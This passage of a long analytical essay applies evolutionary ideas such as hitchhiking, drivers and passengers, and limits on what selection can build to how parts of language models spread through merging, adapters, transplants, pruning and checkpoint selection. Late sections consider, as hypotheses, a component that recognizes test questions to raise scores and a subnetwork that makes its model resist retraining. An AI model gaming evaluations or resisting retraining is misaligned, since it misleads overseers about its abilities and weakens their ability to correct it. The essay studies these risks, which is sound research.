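The Price equation shows how duplicating experts differs from copying a whole checkpoint. Suppose a layer has eight experts and developers duplicate two of them. Let w be the number of copies each expert leaves, which is 2 for the duplicated experts and 1 for the other six, so the average w is 1.25. Let z be 1 for the duplicated experts and 0 for the others. The average of wz is then 0.5, and the covariance within the model is 0.5 − (1.25 × 0.25) = 0.1875. Dividing by 1.25 gives 0.15, which matches the rise in the duplicated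 experts' share from 2/8 to 4/10. In whole-model copying, the covariance within the model is always zero. But developers duplicate these experts because they plan to remove the knowledge stored in them, and the experts' share returns to 2/8 when the duplicates are removed.

### Adapters as separate packages

An adapter is easier to move than an expert because it is usually a small separate file. If A and B are in different adapters, developers can reuse one without the other, but if they share an adapter, they are linked as tightly as in a whole checkpoint. The separation can also be temporary. Developers often add an adapter's values to the main weights to make the model simpler to run, and anyone who copies the model after that also copies the adapter's changes.

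Because adapters are stored in separate files, developers can select each one for what it does, but passengers can still spread. For *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging*, Liu, Je and colleagues (2026) collected 958 adapters that users had published for Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct and tried to reuse them on 62 tasks. They had 100 examples of each task, which they could use either to tune a mixture of 30 existing adapters or to train a new one.

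| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Model without an adapter | 46.7% |
| Mixture of 30 old adapters | 65.2% |
| New adapter alone | 65.7% |
| New adapter mixed with 30 old ones | 67.5% |
| New adapter mixed with 30 adapters of random numbers | 67.2% |

As the last row shows, once the mixture included a new adapter trained for the task, what the old ones had learned hardly mattered. Choosing them at random worked about as well as choosing those with the best scores. Liu and colleagues suggest that the extra adapters helped mainly by reducing overfitting to the 100 examples. An old adapter could therefore end up in a successful model, and be copied with it, without contributing anything it had learned.

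That isn't true of every mixture. Without the new adapter, choosing old ones by their scores clearly beat choosing at random. The team's own adapters, trained on related tasks, also helped more than random numbers did, but not when the team left out the most relevant ones.

In the best version, the program also mixed selectively within each adapter, tuning a separate strength for each block of weights in each layer. One part of an old adapter could therefore pass on strongly while another part contributed almost nothing. The program set these strengths using examples from the task, so they are tied more closely to usefulness than the size rule in TIES is.

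### Choosing which segments to inherit

In evolutionary merging, a program makes many merges, tests them and uses the best as parents for more merges. Some versions don't separate parts. The method in *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) blends two parents in a random ratio that is the same for every weight. In *CoEvo-RSI* (2026), an AI agent picks one earlier checkpoint whole or combines several with TIES, giving each checkpoint a single overall strength.

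*Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* (Abrantes, Lange and Tang, 2025) lets the boundaries between segments evolve. The program picks two models and a random split point in the list of weights. If the mixing ratio is 0.9, the child is about nine-tenths one parent before the split and nine-tenths the other after it. The child joins the population if it beats the worst member. Repeated merges split the weights in more places, so later models can contain many segments that mix earlier models in different proportions.

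This makes linkage depend on distance again, as it does on a chromosome. If the split is equally likely to fall anywhere in a model with 32 equal layers, it separates two parts one layer apart about 3% of the time and parts 16 layers apart half the time. B could still hitchhike on A if it were in the next layer, but much less easily if it were at the other end of the network.

Abrantes and colleagues merged a mathematics model with one that could use a shopping website:

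| Model | Mathematics | Shopping | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics parent | 74.2 | 0.0 | 37.1 |
| Shopping parent | 6.3 | 88.9 | 47.6 |
| Merge with evolving split points | 40.2 | 86.8 | 63.5 |
| Same method without split points | 34.3 | 88.0 | 61.2 |
| Separate method with a fixed ratio for each layer | 47.2 | 50.9 | 49.1 |

The split points helped a little, but the merged model still lost almost half of the mathematics parent's score. Abrantes and colleagues think merging becomes impractical when training has taken models far from their base, which is hard to reconcile with Gilestro's classifiers. The difference may arise because long training on real tasks tends to create conflicts as well as distance from the base.

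Kim, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Darwin Family*, describe a program that searches for separate mixing ratios for attention, feed-forward layers and different blocks of the network. The best merges kept attention closer to one parent and mixed the feed-forward layers more. This pattern recurred in separate runs and in second-generation merges. Their main model scored 86.9% on a set of difficult science questions, compared with 86.2% for its better parent. *Sparsity-Aware Evolution for Model Merging* (2026) treats every block of weights as an independent unit.

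These programs score whole merged models, so the model is still the interactor. When the split is random, every part of a parent is equally likely to reach a given child. This reshuffles parts much as sexual reproduction reshuffles genes, so parts can spread at different rates only through selection among the children, and only if mixing is frequent enough.

People sometimes choose the parts themselves. To make a bilingual image generator, Abrantes and colleagues took the entire text-reading part from a Japanese model because it understood Japanese better, and used evolutionary search only to mix the image-making parts. The new model therefore inherited the Japanese model's text-reading part whole, but only fragments of the rest.

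### Transplanting and pruning

A transplant copies one part of a model into another without the rest. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) describes copying a single attention head from a late checkpoint into the same position in an early one that scored below chance on a test. This change alone closed 35% of the gap between the two checkpoints in a model with 160 million parameters, 68% in one with 410 million and 41% in one with a billion. So transplanting a head can transfer a useful ability, at least between related models.

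Developers can also move larger pieces between models. In *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026), researchers copied runs of layers from a model trained to reason into a matching instruction-tuned model, without further training. When the models have different designs, success depends more on how well the part fits its new model. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) reports that in small models, a block that helps look up earlier information could replace its counterpart in a model from another family, in either direction. In a larger pair, where one model split this job between two blocks and the other mostly used one, the replacement reached an accuracy of only 0.46.

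A transplant can fail even when the part is useful. In *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), transplanting a single part had a reliable effect in only 2 of 360 comparisons, and those two effects went in opposite directions. But the receiving models represented information differently, so a block that worked well in its donor may have received inputs unlike those it was trained on. *Neural Organ Transplantation (NOT)* (2026) addresses this by training the transplanted layers and the layer on each side until they fit, so the transplanted part is no longer an exact copy of the donor's.

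Pruning removes parts of a model to make it smaller. In *DarwinLM* (2025), a program makes offspring of one model, each with more removed from some sections and less from others. It trains the offspring briefly, narrows them to eight, then four, then one, and uses the winner as it was before this training as the next parent.

Pruning selects unusually strongly against passengers like B. Removing B would not lower a model's score, but removing A would, so the offspring that keep A and lose B should do best. If the final model has to be a certain size, every useless part also takes up room that a useful one could have. A and B then compete for space in the same model, which they never do when developers copy a whole checkpoint.

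### Which practices copy parts unequally?

| Practice | What descendants inherit as a unit | Can one part leave more copies than its neighbours? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | Nothing discrete | No, all of a parent's changes shrink equally |
| TIES | A change to a single weight | Yes, depending on its size and direction |
| Routing | A whole expert | Yes, if developers duplicate, replace or remove experts |
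| Reusing adapters | A whole adapter, or a block of one | Yes |
| Merging at random split points | A segment, often blended | Not from the mixing itself, but selection among the merges can cause it |
| Transplanting | A head, block or run of layers | Yes |
| Pruning | Whatever the program keeps | Yes |

Parts can spread separately when developers copy some more than others, but TIES and the duplicated experts show that a part can spread for reasons other than its usefulness. Pruning and evolutionary merging link copying to usefulness by repeatedly testing whole models. Adapters, experts and transplants allow the most direct selection because a developer can copy A without B, although doing so deliberately requires knowing which part is A.

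## How can a passenger be told from a part that earned its place?

Developers can copy A without B once they know which part helped, but they can't learn that from frequencies alone. A part that rises from half the population to three quarters may have helped its models get selected, or it may just have been in models that were selected for other reasons. To call it a driver, we have to show that it meets Godfrey-Smith's causal requirement, meaning that its effects made developers more likely to keep the models that had it.

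### What a regression can separate

Sometimes the existing models are enough to settle the matter. For the eight checkpoints, a regression with B as the only predictor gives B a coefficient of 1, the extra descendant that models with B left on average. With both variants in the regression, the best fit is

descendants = 2 × A + 0 × B

where A and B are 1 for a model that has the variant and 0 for one that doesn't. This predicts all eight models exactly and gives B no credit.

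The zero comes from just two models. The checkpoint with only A left two descendants, as many as each checkpoint with both variants, and the checkpoint with only B left none. The other six all have both variants or neither. The formula 2 × A fits those six perfectly, but so do 2 × B and 5 × A − 3 × B, the last of which would make B harmful. These formulas make the same prediction for all six models, so no statistic could distinguish them, even with a thousand more models of the same two kinds.

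A conclusion based on only two informative models is also fragile. Suppose the checkpoint with only A had scored badly by chance, and the developers had kept just the three with both variants. The regression would then give A and B a coefficient of 1 each, so misjudging a single checkpoint would give a useless part half the credit. Real checkpoints also differ in thousands of places, and a training run may leave only 31 checkpoints to compare. With so many more parts than models, a huge number of formulas would fit perfectly.

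### A thousand relatives

Public collections contain far more than 31 models, but many of those models are related. For example, a collection might contain 500 models fine-tuned from a base called P and 500 from a base called Q. Only P has B, and fine-tuning never adds or removes it. If 12% of the models from P have been fine-tuned further, compared with 6% of those from Q, a test that treats the models as independent will put the probability of so large a gap arising by chance at about one in a thousand.

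But B differs between only two models here, P and Q, and the other 998 or so observations mostly copy that one difference. P might have a better licence, a more famous developer or a useful A. In 1985, Joseph Felsenstein described the same problem in comparisons between species, and biologists now use family trees to correct for it. For models, the strength of the evidence depends on how many separate times B appeared or disappeared. Siblings that differ in B are much more informative than distant cousins, though they may differ in other parts too. Most models on Hugging Face don't name a parent, so siblings are often hard to tell from cousins.

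### Crossing evolved yeast with its ancestor

Yeast biologists can create the missing combinations. Buskirk, Peace and Lang (2017), in *Hitchhiking and epistasis give rise to cohort dynamics in adapting populations*, studied 116 mutations in 11 lineages of yeast that had evolved without sex in the laboratory. Each lineage had about ten of these mutations, all linked. The team crossed the evolved yeast with its ancestor, which had none of the mutations, and collected thousands of spores. Each spore inherited a random combination of its evolved parent's mutations, with about an even chance of getting each one.

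The team then used sequencing to identify the mutations that drove growth. A passenger should stay in about half of the spores' descendants, because it now occurs equally often in good and bad combinations of mutations. A driver should spread, and the more it raises fitness, the faster it should do so. A driver that raised fitness by 3.3%, which was typical in the study, would go from 50% to about 84% of the population in 50 generations, while one that raised it by 0.5% would reach only 56%.

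About a fifth of the 116 mutations were drivers, nearly 80% had no detectable effect, and less than 1% were harmful. The mutations had spread in 31 cohorts, a third of which had no identifiable driver. Hitchhiking alone could explain how that third rose and fell. *Improved use of a public good*, a 2013 study, used a similar cross on twelve clones of a yeast strain that mutates unusually fast. It identified 80 probable drivers among 1,521 mutations, or about 5%.

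An effect can be real but too small to detect. *Spontaneous single-nucleotide substitutions and microsatellite mutations have distinct distributions of fitness effects*, a 2024 study, estimates that about 88% of new yeast mutations are harmful but reduce growth by less than 1%, which ordinary tests would often miss. Ten mutations that each reduce growth by 0.3% would look like neutral passengers if tested separately, but together they would reduce it by about 3%, nearly enough to cancel the benefit of a typical driver.

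Buskirk and colleagues also found two mutations, in the genes *HSL7* and *KEL1*, that were much more useful together than apart. Neither had a substantial effect on its own, so someone who added them to the ancestor one at a time would have classified both as passengers. Buskirk and colleagues could detect the combined effect because the cross mixed mutations at random and produced some spores with both.

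### Removing a component

Researchers can test a network component by ablating it, which means replacing its output with zero, its average value, or its output on other text. They then measure the model's score again. If the score falls, the model was using the component.

A component may matter even when ablating it causes only a small fall in performance. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that after they ablated one attention layer, another layer compensated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports the same effect for individual attention heads in several models, though the compensation was incomplete and varied widely between heads.

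Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the parts which seem to compensate were active all along. They asked four language models whether statements were true, and found that one or two neurons carried more than half of each model's verdict. Of 81 later units, 52 were counterweights, which push against these neurons even in an intact model. That share may be unusual, because the team picked units whose weights were connected to words about truth. If a neuron adds 5 points to a score and a counterweight takes away 2 of them, deleting the neuron lowers the score by only 3, because the counterweight stops taking away its 2.

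The 3-point figure underestimates the neuron's contribution if the aim is to study how the model works. It is probably the right number for explaining why developers chose the model, because the score would have been 3 points lower without the neuron. Duplicates are harder to judge. If two heads do the same job and either is enough, removing one doesn't lower the score, so both look like passengers until someone removes them together.

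Removing a component can also exaggerate its importance, because the later layers then receive inputs unlike any in training. Researchers usually check for this by removing randomly chosen components from the same layers and seeing whether that does as much damage, but a single random set can be misleading. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports a value of 36% after removing the first random set of heads from Pythia 1B, compared with an average of 8% for eight other sets. Further tests didn't explain why the first set differed.

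Even a perfect removal test shows only whether a model needs a part, not whether the part helped the model get selected. Deleting the first layer would ruin almost any language model, but if eight checkpoints all have the same first layer, that layer can't explain why developers kept four and discarded the others. Explaining the selection requires comparing a part with the versions in competing checkpoints.

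### Adding the new version or restoring the old one

Bacteria don't mix their genes by mating as yeast does, so *Molecular Clock of Neutral Mutations in a Fitness-Increasing Evolutionary Process*, a 2015 study of *E. coli*, built the strains it needed to compare. Five mutations had spread together and were in most of the population by generation 5,802. One of them disabled *mutH*, a gene that helps to repair DNA. The researchers made five strains by adding each mutation separately to the earlier genome, and five more by reversing each one separately in the later genome. Growth rates showed that the *mutH* mutation had hitchhiked on at least one of the other four.

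A transplant puts the chosen model's version of a component into its parent or a rival, and a restoration puts the older version back into the chosen model. Both procedures work on networks that share a layout. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (2025) describes transplanting parts of a fine-tuned model into the original to find a set that is enough to reproduce what the fine-tuned model had learned. The method can use the new weights for some words in a text and the old weights for the rest.

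If a transplant raises the score, the component can help in at least one other model. If a restoration lowers the score, the chosen model was benefiting from the newer version. The two tests can disagree when parts interact. Suppose a parent scores 60, its descendant scores 64, and they differ in two parts:

| How the two parts work | Score with one new part | Effect of adding one to the parent | Effect of restoring one in the descendant |
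|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 62 | +2 | −2 |
| Only together | 60 | 0 | −4 |
| As duplicates | 64 | +4 | 0 |

When parts work only together, each looks useless in a transplant but appears responsible for the entire gain in a restoration. Duplicates show the reverse pattern. Only running both tests reveals the interaction.

A transplant can also bring passengers with it. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) deals with this in an experiment that moved a belief from one checkpoint to another. The researchers had taught the belief to a base model using a mixture of special documents and ordinary training text, so the change in the weights included whatever the model had learned from the ordinary text. They therefore trained a second copy on the ordinary text alone and subtracted its weights:

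transplanted change = weights after mixed training − weights after ordinary training

A transplant should also be tested at other locations in the network. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* describes an experiment in which researchers moved layers from a reasoning model into an instruction-tuned one. They then shifted the transplant along the network two layers at a time, keeping its width the same, and analyzed 76 positions from this sweep. If a transplant helps equally at every position, the benefit doesn't come from the particular layers first picked.

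Restoration has a similar weakness to removal. During training, other components may have adjusted to the new version of a head, so putting back the old version can make the network perform worse than it would have if the head had never changed. Restoring several other heads that changed by a similar amount would show how much of the damage comes from the mismatch.

### Training again from different seeds

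A random seed sets a model's starting weights, the order of its training data, or both. If a component reappears in runs with different seeds, training probably tends to produce it. *PolyPythias* (2025) describes a collection of models made for questions like this, with ten seeds at each of five sizes. The collection required 45 new training runs.

Matching parts across models takes some care, because the same kind of head can develop in different places. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) tracks heads that attend to the previous token in versions of the tiny model Pythia-14M trained from different seeds. These heads appeared after about 1,000 training steps regardless of the seed, but their positions varied considerably.

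*Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (Bali, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) compared heads by which words they attend to. It covered 26 model designs, most of them trained 50 times and the largest 5 times. In one eight-layer design, first-layer heads had almost perfect matches in the other runs (a similarity of 1.0), but the average similarity fell to about 0.70 in the fifth layer.

Unmatched heads are not necessarily passengers. When Bali and colleagues removed heads one at a time, those that varied between runs tended to matter more in the later layers, although the correlations were small and noisy. Using a different form of weight decay made heads much more consistent in the deeper models but barely changed the models' performance. Whether a head reappears therefore depends partly on training settings that have little to do with its usefulness.

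Biologists face the same trade-off when they look for genes that mutate repeatedly. According to the 2026 study *Module-Selection Balance in the Evolution of Modular Organisms*, requiring more independent mutations in a gene gives a list with a higher share of useful genes but misses more of them. In Lehigh University's *Yeast Genetics Could Offer Clues to Cancer's Growth*, Gregory Lang says that his team's earlier searches for repeated mutations missed those that were rare or had weak effects.

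Repetition is also weaker evidence in networks than in yeast. A mutation that becomes common in many separate yeast populations has usually spread by selection each time. A head can develop under every seed even if nobody selects between models, because it reduces the training loss or is an easy by-product of the design. A test closer to the yeast experiments would repeat the selection in many separate populations of models and check whether the part is more common in the chosen checkpoints than in the discarded ones. Over enough runs, a pure passenger should be equally common in both on average.

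### Which score counts?

All these tests should use the same score the developers used to choose the model. If the developers only tested arithmetic, a head that greatly improves the model's poetry is a passenger, while a head that biases the model toward answer C is a driver if C happened to be correct unusually often on their test. Later benchmarks may show that the first head is valuable and the second is worthless, but this doesn't change why the developers kept the model.

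Classifying a part requires the original questions, the scoring program, the rival checkpoints and the rule for choosing between them. The rule can matter as much as the score. For example, a component that helped the released version of Paritok-4B pass its developers' four practical tests could have been decisive even if it lowered the overall score.

The original questions show what caused a past choice, but testing whether a part would help again takes many fresh questions of the same kind. Suppose a head corrects 3% of a model's answers and spoils 2%, for a net gain of one point. On 300 fresh questions, the margin of error (two standard errors) would be about 2.6 points, so the test could easily miss the gain. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 2,000 questions.

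### An experiment for one attention head

To test whether a particular head in the twelfth layer helped a checkpoint beat the runner-up from the same training run, researchers could imitate the yeast cross. They would divide the weights that differ between the two checkpoints into 20 blocks, with the head as one block, and build 400 hybrids by taking each block from either checkpoint at random. Building the hybrids requires only copying weights, with no training, and giving each one a 300-question test would produce 120,000 answers.

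About 200 hybrids would have the winner's version of the head and 200 the runner-up's. If hybrid scores had a standard deviation of 3 points, the standard error of the difference between the two groups' average scores would be about 0.3 points. The groups would also show whether the head's effect depended on any other block. If most hybrids scored well below both checkpoints, the blocks would be too dependent on each other for these averages to mean much, and the researchers would have to use larger blocks.

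The last step would be to put the runner-up's version of the head into the winner and apply the developers' rule again, first with the original questions and then with about 2,000 fresh ones:

| Result on the original questions | Result on fresh questions | What the head was |
|---|---|---|
| The winner would have lost | Score falls | A driver |
| The winner would have lost | No clear change | A driver, but only by luck |
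| No change | No clear change | A passenger |
| No change | Score falls | A useful part that the test missed, so a passenger in this choice |
| Score rises | Score rises | A harmful passenger |

If the winning checkpoint's score falls but it still wins, the head contributed without being decisive. This may be the usual result, because a lead of one percentage point on 300 questions is only three answers, and each of dozens of small differences between the two checkpoints could have changed one answer.

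## Can hitchhiking produce parts adapted to their own survival?

A passenger can reach every model in a lineage through a single choice. Among the eight checkpoints, B would have spread to all of them if A had started in a single model that also had B, but that would not have made B any better at surviving.

Persistence only means that a part is still there. A part is adapted to its own survival if it has certain features because they helped earlier versions of it last or leave copies. Someone who found B in every model of a long lineage could easily mistake its persistence for adaptation.

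### What repeated choices can build

Suppose ten features would make a passenger very hard to remove, and each turns up by chance in one new version out of 16. Each round, the developers train 16 candidates from the current model and keep one. If each feature also raised the evaluation score, and descendants kept the features they already had, the lineage could collect them one at a time. A round has a 64% chance of producing the next feature, so collecting all ten would take about 16 rounds, or 250 candidates.

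If the features don't affect the score, developers don't select for or against them. Each feature stays about as common as chance makes it, and a model with all ten turns up about once in 16¹⁰ (1.1 trillion) candidates. Testing more models hardly helps. Arthur calculates that a billion random guesses should find a particular sequence of about six letters, and that a billion times as many guesses would find one of only about twelve.

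Cumulative adaptation therefore requires that a part's features affect its copying in the same way over many rounds, and that its descendants keep most of what their ancestors gained. Arthur uses the term "error threshold" for the point at which losses make the search no better than random guessing.

Hitchhiking doesn't meet the first requirement. An improved version of B beside A leaves only as many copies as the old version would. Hitchhiking with ten different drivers in turn wouldn't change this, because the improved version is no more likely than the old one to be beside the next driver.

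This argument has a gap, because a part can affect how long it lasts without affecting the developers' choice. Some parts survive further training better than others. Suppose each round of training leaves the old version of B intact in half of the models that have it, and the improved version in 95%. After five rounds, 3% of the old copies and 77% of the improved copies remain. If the two versions started out equally common, the improved version now makes up 96% of the surviving copies, although the developers never noticed either version.

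So survival can provide the link, as well as copying. In *Selection for Function, Persistence, and Darwinian Evolution*, Thomas, Hamant and colleagues (2026) distinguish persistence alone, which tends to have more transient effects, from persistence combined with growth or reproduction, which can lead to cumulative change. A lineage of models reproduces, so resistance to training could in principle build up over many rounds.

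But a part can resist training most easily by staying inactive. If it is never active on the new data, only weight decay changes its weights, as with glitch tokens. This kind of selection would therefore probably favour inactive parts long before it produced complex mechanisms for self-protection.

### Four bits from sixteen models

Information theory gives a rough limit on how much developers can build by choosing among models. A bit is the information needed to settle a question with two equally likely answers. Choosing one model out of k conveys at most log₂ k bits, so choosing one of 16 conveys at most 4 bits, and ten such rounds convey at most 40. Forty bits are just enough to specify the ten features above, and only if every choice depended on those features alone.

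*Selection As Noisy Channel*, a blog post that brings together results from population genetics, gives a matching figure for genes. Spreading a variant from a starting frequency p₀ to the whole population requires −log₂ p₀ bits, whether selection is strong or weak. Strong selection uses more bits per generation but finishes sooner. A single mutation in a population of a million needs about 20 bits to reach the whole population.

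When the developers kept four of the eight checkpoints, the choice conveyed 1 bit, which A's rise from half to all of the models used up. The same method gives B's rise from 50% to 75% a value of

0.75 × log₂(0.75/0.5) + 0.25 × log₂(0.25/0.5) ≈ 0.19 bits

This is not extra information. It comes entirely from B's association with A, and the developers learned nothing about whether B was worth having.

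Chance lowers the limit further. Choosing one of 31 checkpoints conveys up to 5 bits, but much of that may reflect luck in the test questions, as the fine-tuning results of Chang and colleagues suggested. For a reproducing population, *Selection As Noisy Channel* offers the approximation

bits per generation ≤ ½ × log₂(1 + N × V)

where N is the effective size of the population and V is the variance in the logarithm of fitness. For 1,000 individuals whose fitness has a standard deviation of 5%, the limit is about 0.9 bits. The formula assumes that numbers of offspring vary by chance, so it describes yeast better than it describes a team that always trains from the top-scoring model.

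At 16 bits per weight, 40 bits would specify two and a half weights. An attention head in a model with 7 billion weights typically has about two million weights. That comparison exaggerates the difficulty, because many different settings of those weights would do the same job. Useful changes can also be very small. Morris and colleagues reported in 2026 that changing only 13 parameters was enough to teach a model mathematical reasoning tasks. At 16 bits each, specifying those parameters would take 208 bits, which would still require 52 rounds of choosing one model from 16.

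Training can supply far more information than selection can. PLaMo 2's developers saved a checkpoint every 250 million tokens. If the model retained only a thousandth of a bit per token, it would gain 250,000 bits between checkpoints. A complex passenger must therefore have come mainly from training.

The limit applies only to choosing a checkpoint. Developers can put much more information into the next model by studying the test results and then rewriting the training data, though most of it still reaches the weights through training.

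### What training has already supplied

A few bits can have a large effect if they select something that training has already built. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) made up to 5,000 copies of a pretrained model, added small random changes to every weight in each, and tested them all on a task. They kept the best copies, typically 50, and combined their answers by vote. On Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic, this raised Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct's score from 10.8% to 63.6%.

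Gan and Isola conclude that large pretrained models are surrounded by "task experts", slightly different versions that do better at a particular task. In the Qwen2.5 family, the share of random changes that improved performance rose steadily as models grew from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. The improved versions were mostly specialists, and the changes that helped most on one task tended to hurt performance on others.

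Choosing the best of 5,000 copies provides at most 12.3 bits of information, far too little to build a skill at arithmetic puzzles. The skill must have come from pretraining, and Gan and Isola's comparisons support this. Random changes to untrained networks achieved almost nothing at any size, and they didn't improve a GPT-2 model with 0.1 billion parameters. These results fit Arthur's account of complexity, in which how hard something is to find depends on where the search starts. For example, finding the last letter of a 23-letter sequence is easy if the other 22 are already in place.

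Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains but found a simpler explanation. They left the weights unchanged and gave each copy a fixed random preference for some tokens over others. With the same selection and voting, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct's score on a set of mathematics problems rose from 63.3% to 81.3%, compared with 74.7% when they changed the weights. Variety, selection and voting were therefore enough to produce the gains, whether or not there are experts nearby. Because training alone had set the weights, the result is even stronger evidence that selection did not build the ability.

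Most of the changes in a winning copy are probably unnecessary, but copying the winner preserves them all. In the same experiments, every weight in Gan and Isola's copies differed from the original. Yet when Dufour and colleagues changed only one component in the first block of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, they still got at least 85% of the full gain on Countdown, whichever component they picked.

Fine-tuning often seems to bring out existing abilities too. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, trained adapters for 18 language models and split each adapter's effect into a constant part, which was the same for every input, and a part that varied. The constant part alone kept 85% of the improvement on 17 tasks. They then trained a much smaller adapter that could add only one fixed list of numbers at each layer. It averaged 74.6% accuracy, compared with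 74.5% for an ordinary adapter and 62.0% for the original models.

The constant part kept the least of the gain, 74%, when the model had to learn an arbitrary rule such as a cipher. Gröger and colleagues found that the original model could use a table of substitutions but had to learn the table itself in training. A cipher that rearranges all 26 letters takes about 88 bits to specify, so developers would need at least 23 rounds of choosing one model from 16 to find a particular cipher by selection alone.

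The information limit therefore applies to building a part, and gives much less reason to think that selection could not find one. If training had already brought a model close to some self-protecting behaviour, selecting among a few thousand variants might be enough to produce it.

### Mutators and recombination modifiers

Some genes spread by hitchhiking because of what they do. A mutator is a gene variant that raises the mutation rate, often by disabling DNA repair. Most of the mutations it causes are harmful or useless, but some are useful, and in an asexual organism these stay linked to it. If one cell in 1,000 carries a mutator that raises its mutation rate 100-fold, about 9% of all new useful mutations will arise in cells with the mutator. For a neutral variant at the same frequency, the figure would be only 0.1%.

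The mutator has the repeated causal link that B lacks. It doesn't help the cell directly, but it makes useful neighbours more likely, and can keep doing so in later generations. *Mutational Spectrum Drives the Rise of Mutator Bacteria* (2013) notes that researchers routinely find mutator strains in laboratories and patients. Their spread depends on the bacteria not exchanging genes and on large improvements being available, as they often are when bacteria adapt to a host or an antibiotic.

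Recombination should, in theory, remove the mutators' advantage. According to *Mutator dynamics in sexual and asexual experimental populations of yeast* (2011), sexual populations are predicted to separate mutators from the useful mutations they cause, and mutators then decline because they keep causing harmful ones. Mutation rates can also fall in asexual populations. *Rapid evolution of mutation rate and spectrum* (2022) describes bacteria that had lost a DNA repair system and could not regain it, but evolved lower mutation rates in other ways.

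A mutator can be a cell state rather than a gene. *Phenotype switching of the mutation rate facilitates adaptive evolution* (2023) simulated cells that switched in and out of a state with a high mutation rate. The state hitchhiked with the useful mutations it produced, as long as cells didn't switch back too quickly.

The learning rate in population-based training can spread in much the same way, because Jaderberg and colleagues' program copied it along with the weights it had helped to produce. A component that made further training more productive could have a similar effect. That component would be a driver if developers chose checkpoints by how well each responded to more training, as the SLAI T-Rex team did.

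Genes that increase recombination can also spread through their effects on their neighbours. *Selfish Genes, Pleiotropy and the Origin of Recombination* (Hey, 1998) explains a result that Sally Otto and Nick Barton published in 1997. When selection acts on many linked genes, a new mutation can get stuck in a poor genome. If it increases recombination, some of its copies will move into better genomes and spread with them. The mutation then behaves as if it were beneficial, even if it has no other effect.

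Hey simulated small populations and found that useful mutations were more likely to take over if they also increased recombination. However, the effect should usually be weak for any one gene, and mutations that change only recombination are probably rare.

A part that made its model easier to merge might benefit similarly. Gilestro found that models with clashing answer formats merge badly, so a model that uses a common format could pass its other parts on to more merged descendants. There is no such advantage when developers copy whole checkpoints, because every part stays with its original neighbours.

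Mutators and recombination modifiers show that hitchhiking doesn't always depend on a chance association, but they don't show that it can build complicated parts. The bacterial mutator described earlier arose through a simple change, a mutation that disabled one repair gene.

### When conditions change

A component that spread by hitchhiking can later be selected for its own effects if developers change the test. Suppose B has no effect on arithmetic but makes a model better at chemistry. As long as the developers test only arithmetic, B's spread depends on the other components in the models that contain it. Once they add chemistry questions, versions of B with larger benefits can be copied into more later models, and selection can start to improve B. B was available to be improved because it had already spread, but its usefulness in chemistry doesn't explain that earlier spread.

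Hitchhiking components can become harmful in the same way. Gan and Isola's specialists often did worse on tasks that weren't used to select them. A developer who selected a model for its performance on Countdown could pass on a weakness in chemistry to all the models built from it before anyone tested for that weakness.

Evolution often reuses parts like this. If a genome has two copies of a gene, one can evolve a new function while the other keeps the old one. Later training might likewise adapt a useless duplicate in a neural network to a new function. But future usefulness can't help a part spread now unless the part's presence already affects which models developers choose or how they train them.

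### Parts that affect the evaluation

Some parts raise a model's score without improving the ability the test is supposed to measure. These parts are drivers, because the scoring program and its quirks are part of the environment that selects checkpoints. In the yeast experiments, the environment likewise determined which cells reproduced.

Answer formats are a good example. When Gan and Isola applied their method to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems rose to 86.7%. On 12.3% of the questions, the original model gave the wrong number and the selected copies gave the right one. On another 19.0%, the original model found the right number but didn't put it where the scoring program checks for it. More than half of the improvement therefore came from fixing the format of answers.

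Dufour and colleagues found a less benign example in a test of classifying chemical reactions. Their method reached 42.7% accuracy, compared with 39.4% for random changes to the weights, partly because it chose the most common reaction type more often. On balanced accuracy, which counts every type equally, it scored 26.7%, compared with 29.7% for random changes.

If developers use the same scoring program for many rounds, small changes that exploit it can accumulate just as real improvements can. A component that recognized test questions and changed the model's answers to them would meet every requirement for cumulative selection if the changes raised the score and descendants inherited them. Selection would then favour better and better ways of passing the test, which would help the component survive whether or not they helped the model's users.

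### Could a subnetwork come to protect itself?

One worry about advanced AI is that a subnetwork, a connected group of units inside a larger model, might come to promote its own survival, for example by making the model resist retraining. Hitchhiking could preserve such a subnetwork and spread it to every descendant of a good checkpoint, but it can't explain why the subnetwork would be so well suited to protecting itself.

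Training would be the most likely explanation for a subnetwork that protects itself. Arthur counts ordinary gradient-based training as cumulative selection on a network's weights, because weights far from their best values change quickly while weights near them change slowly. This process can build complex parts because it runs for thousands of steps and responds to what each weight does. But it favours parts that reduce the training loss, so self-protection would develop only if it helped reduce the loss or was a by-product of something that did. The fully formed subnetwork could then hitchhike in any checkpoint that scored well for other reasons.

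Selection by developers could also shape the subnetwork if the subnetwork affected the model's evaluation, or if developers copied some parts of the model more than others. If they copied the subnetwork more than other parts, it could spread at the expense of the rest of the model, as a segregation distorter spreads at the expense of an organism's other genes.

Saved checkpoints could help tell these histories apart. If training built the subnetwork and hitchhiking preserved it, it should form within a training run, and versions that protect themselves better should be no more common among the checkpoints developers kept than among those they discarded. If the developers' choices shaped it, they should have tended to keep checkpoints with those versions over repeated rounds of selection. A subnetwork that only hitchhiked could still be dangerous, so finding that it had done so would not justify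 leaving it in place.

### When linked parts form one individual

Parts might also come to act together by forming coalitions, according to an evolutionary argument about separate replicators that live in groups. Within a group, members that exploit the others do best, but groups whose members cooperate grow faster than groups full of cheats. Selection between groups can then favour members that keep outsiders out, suppress cheating and reproduce only together. A group whose members do all this reproduces as a unit, and its members become something like its genome.

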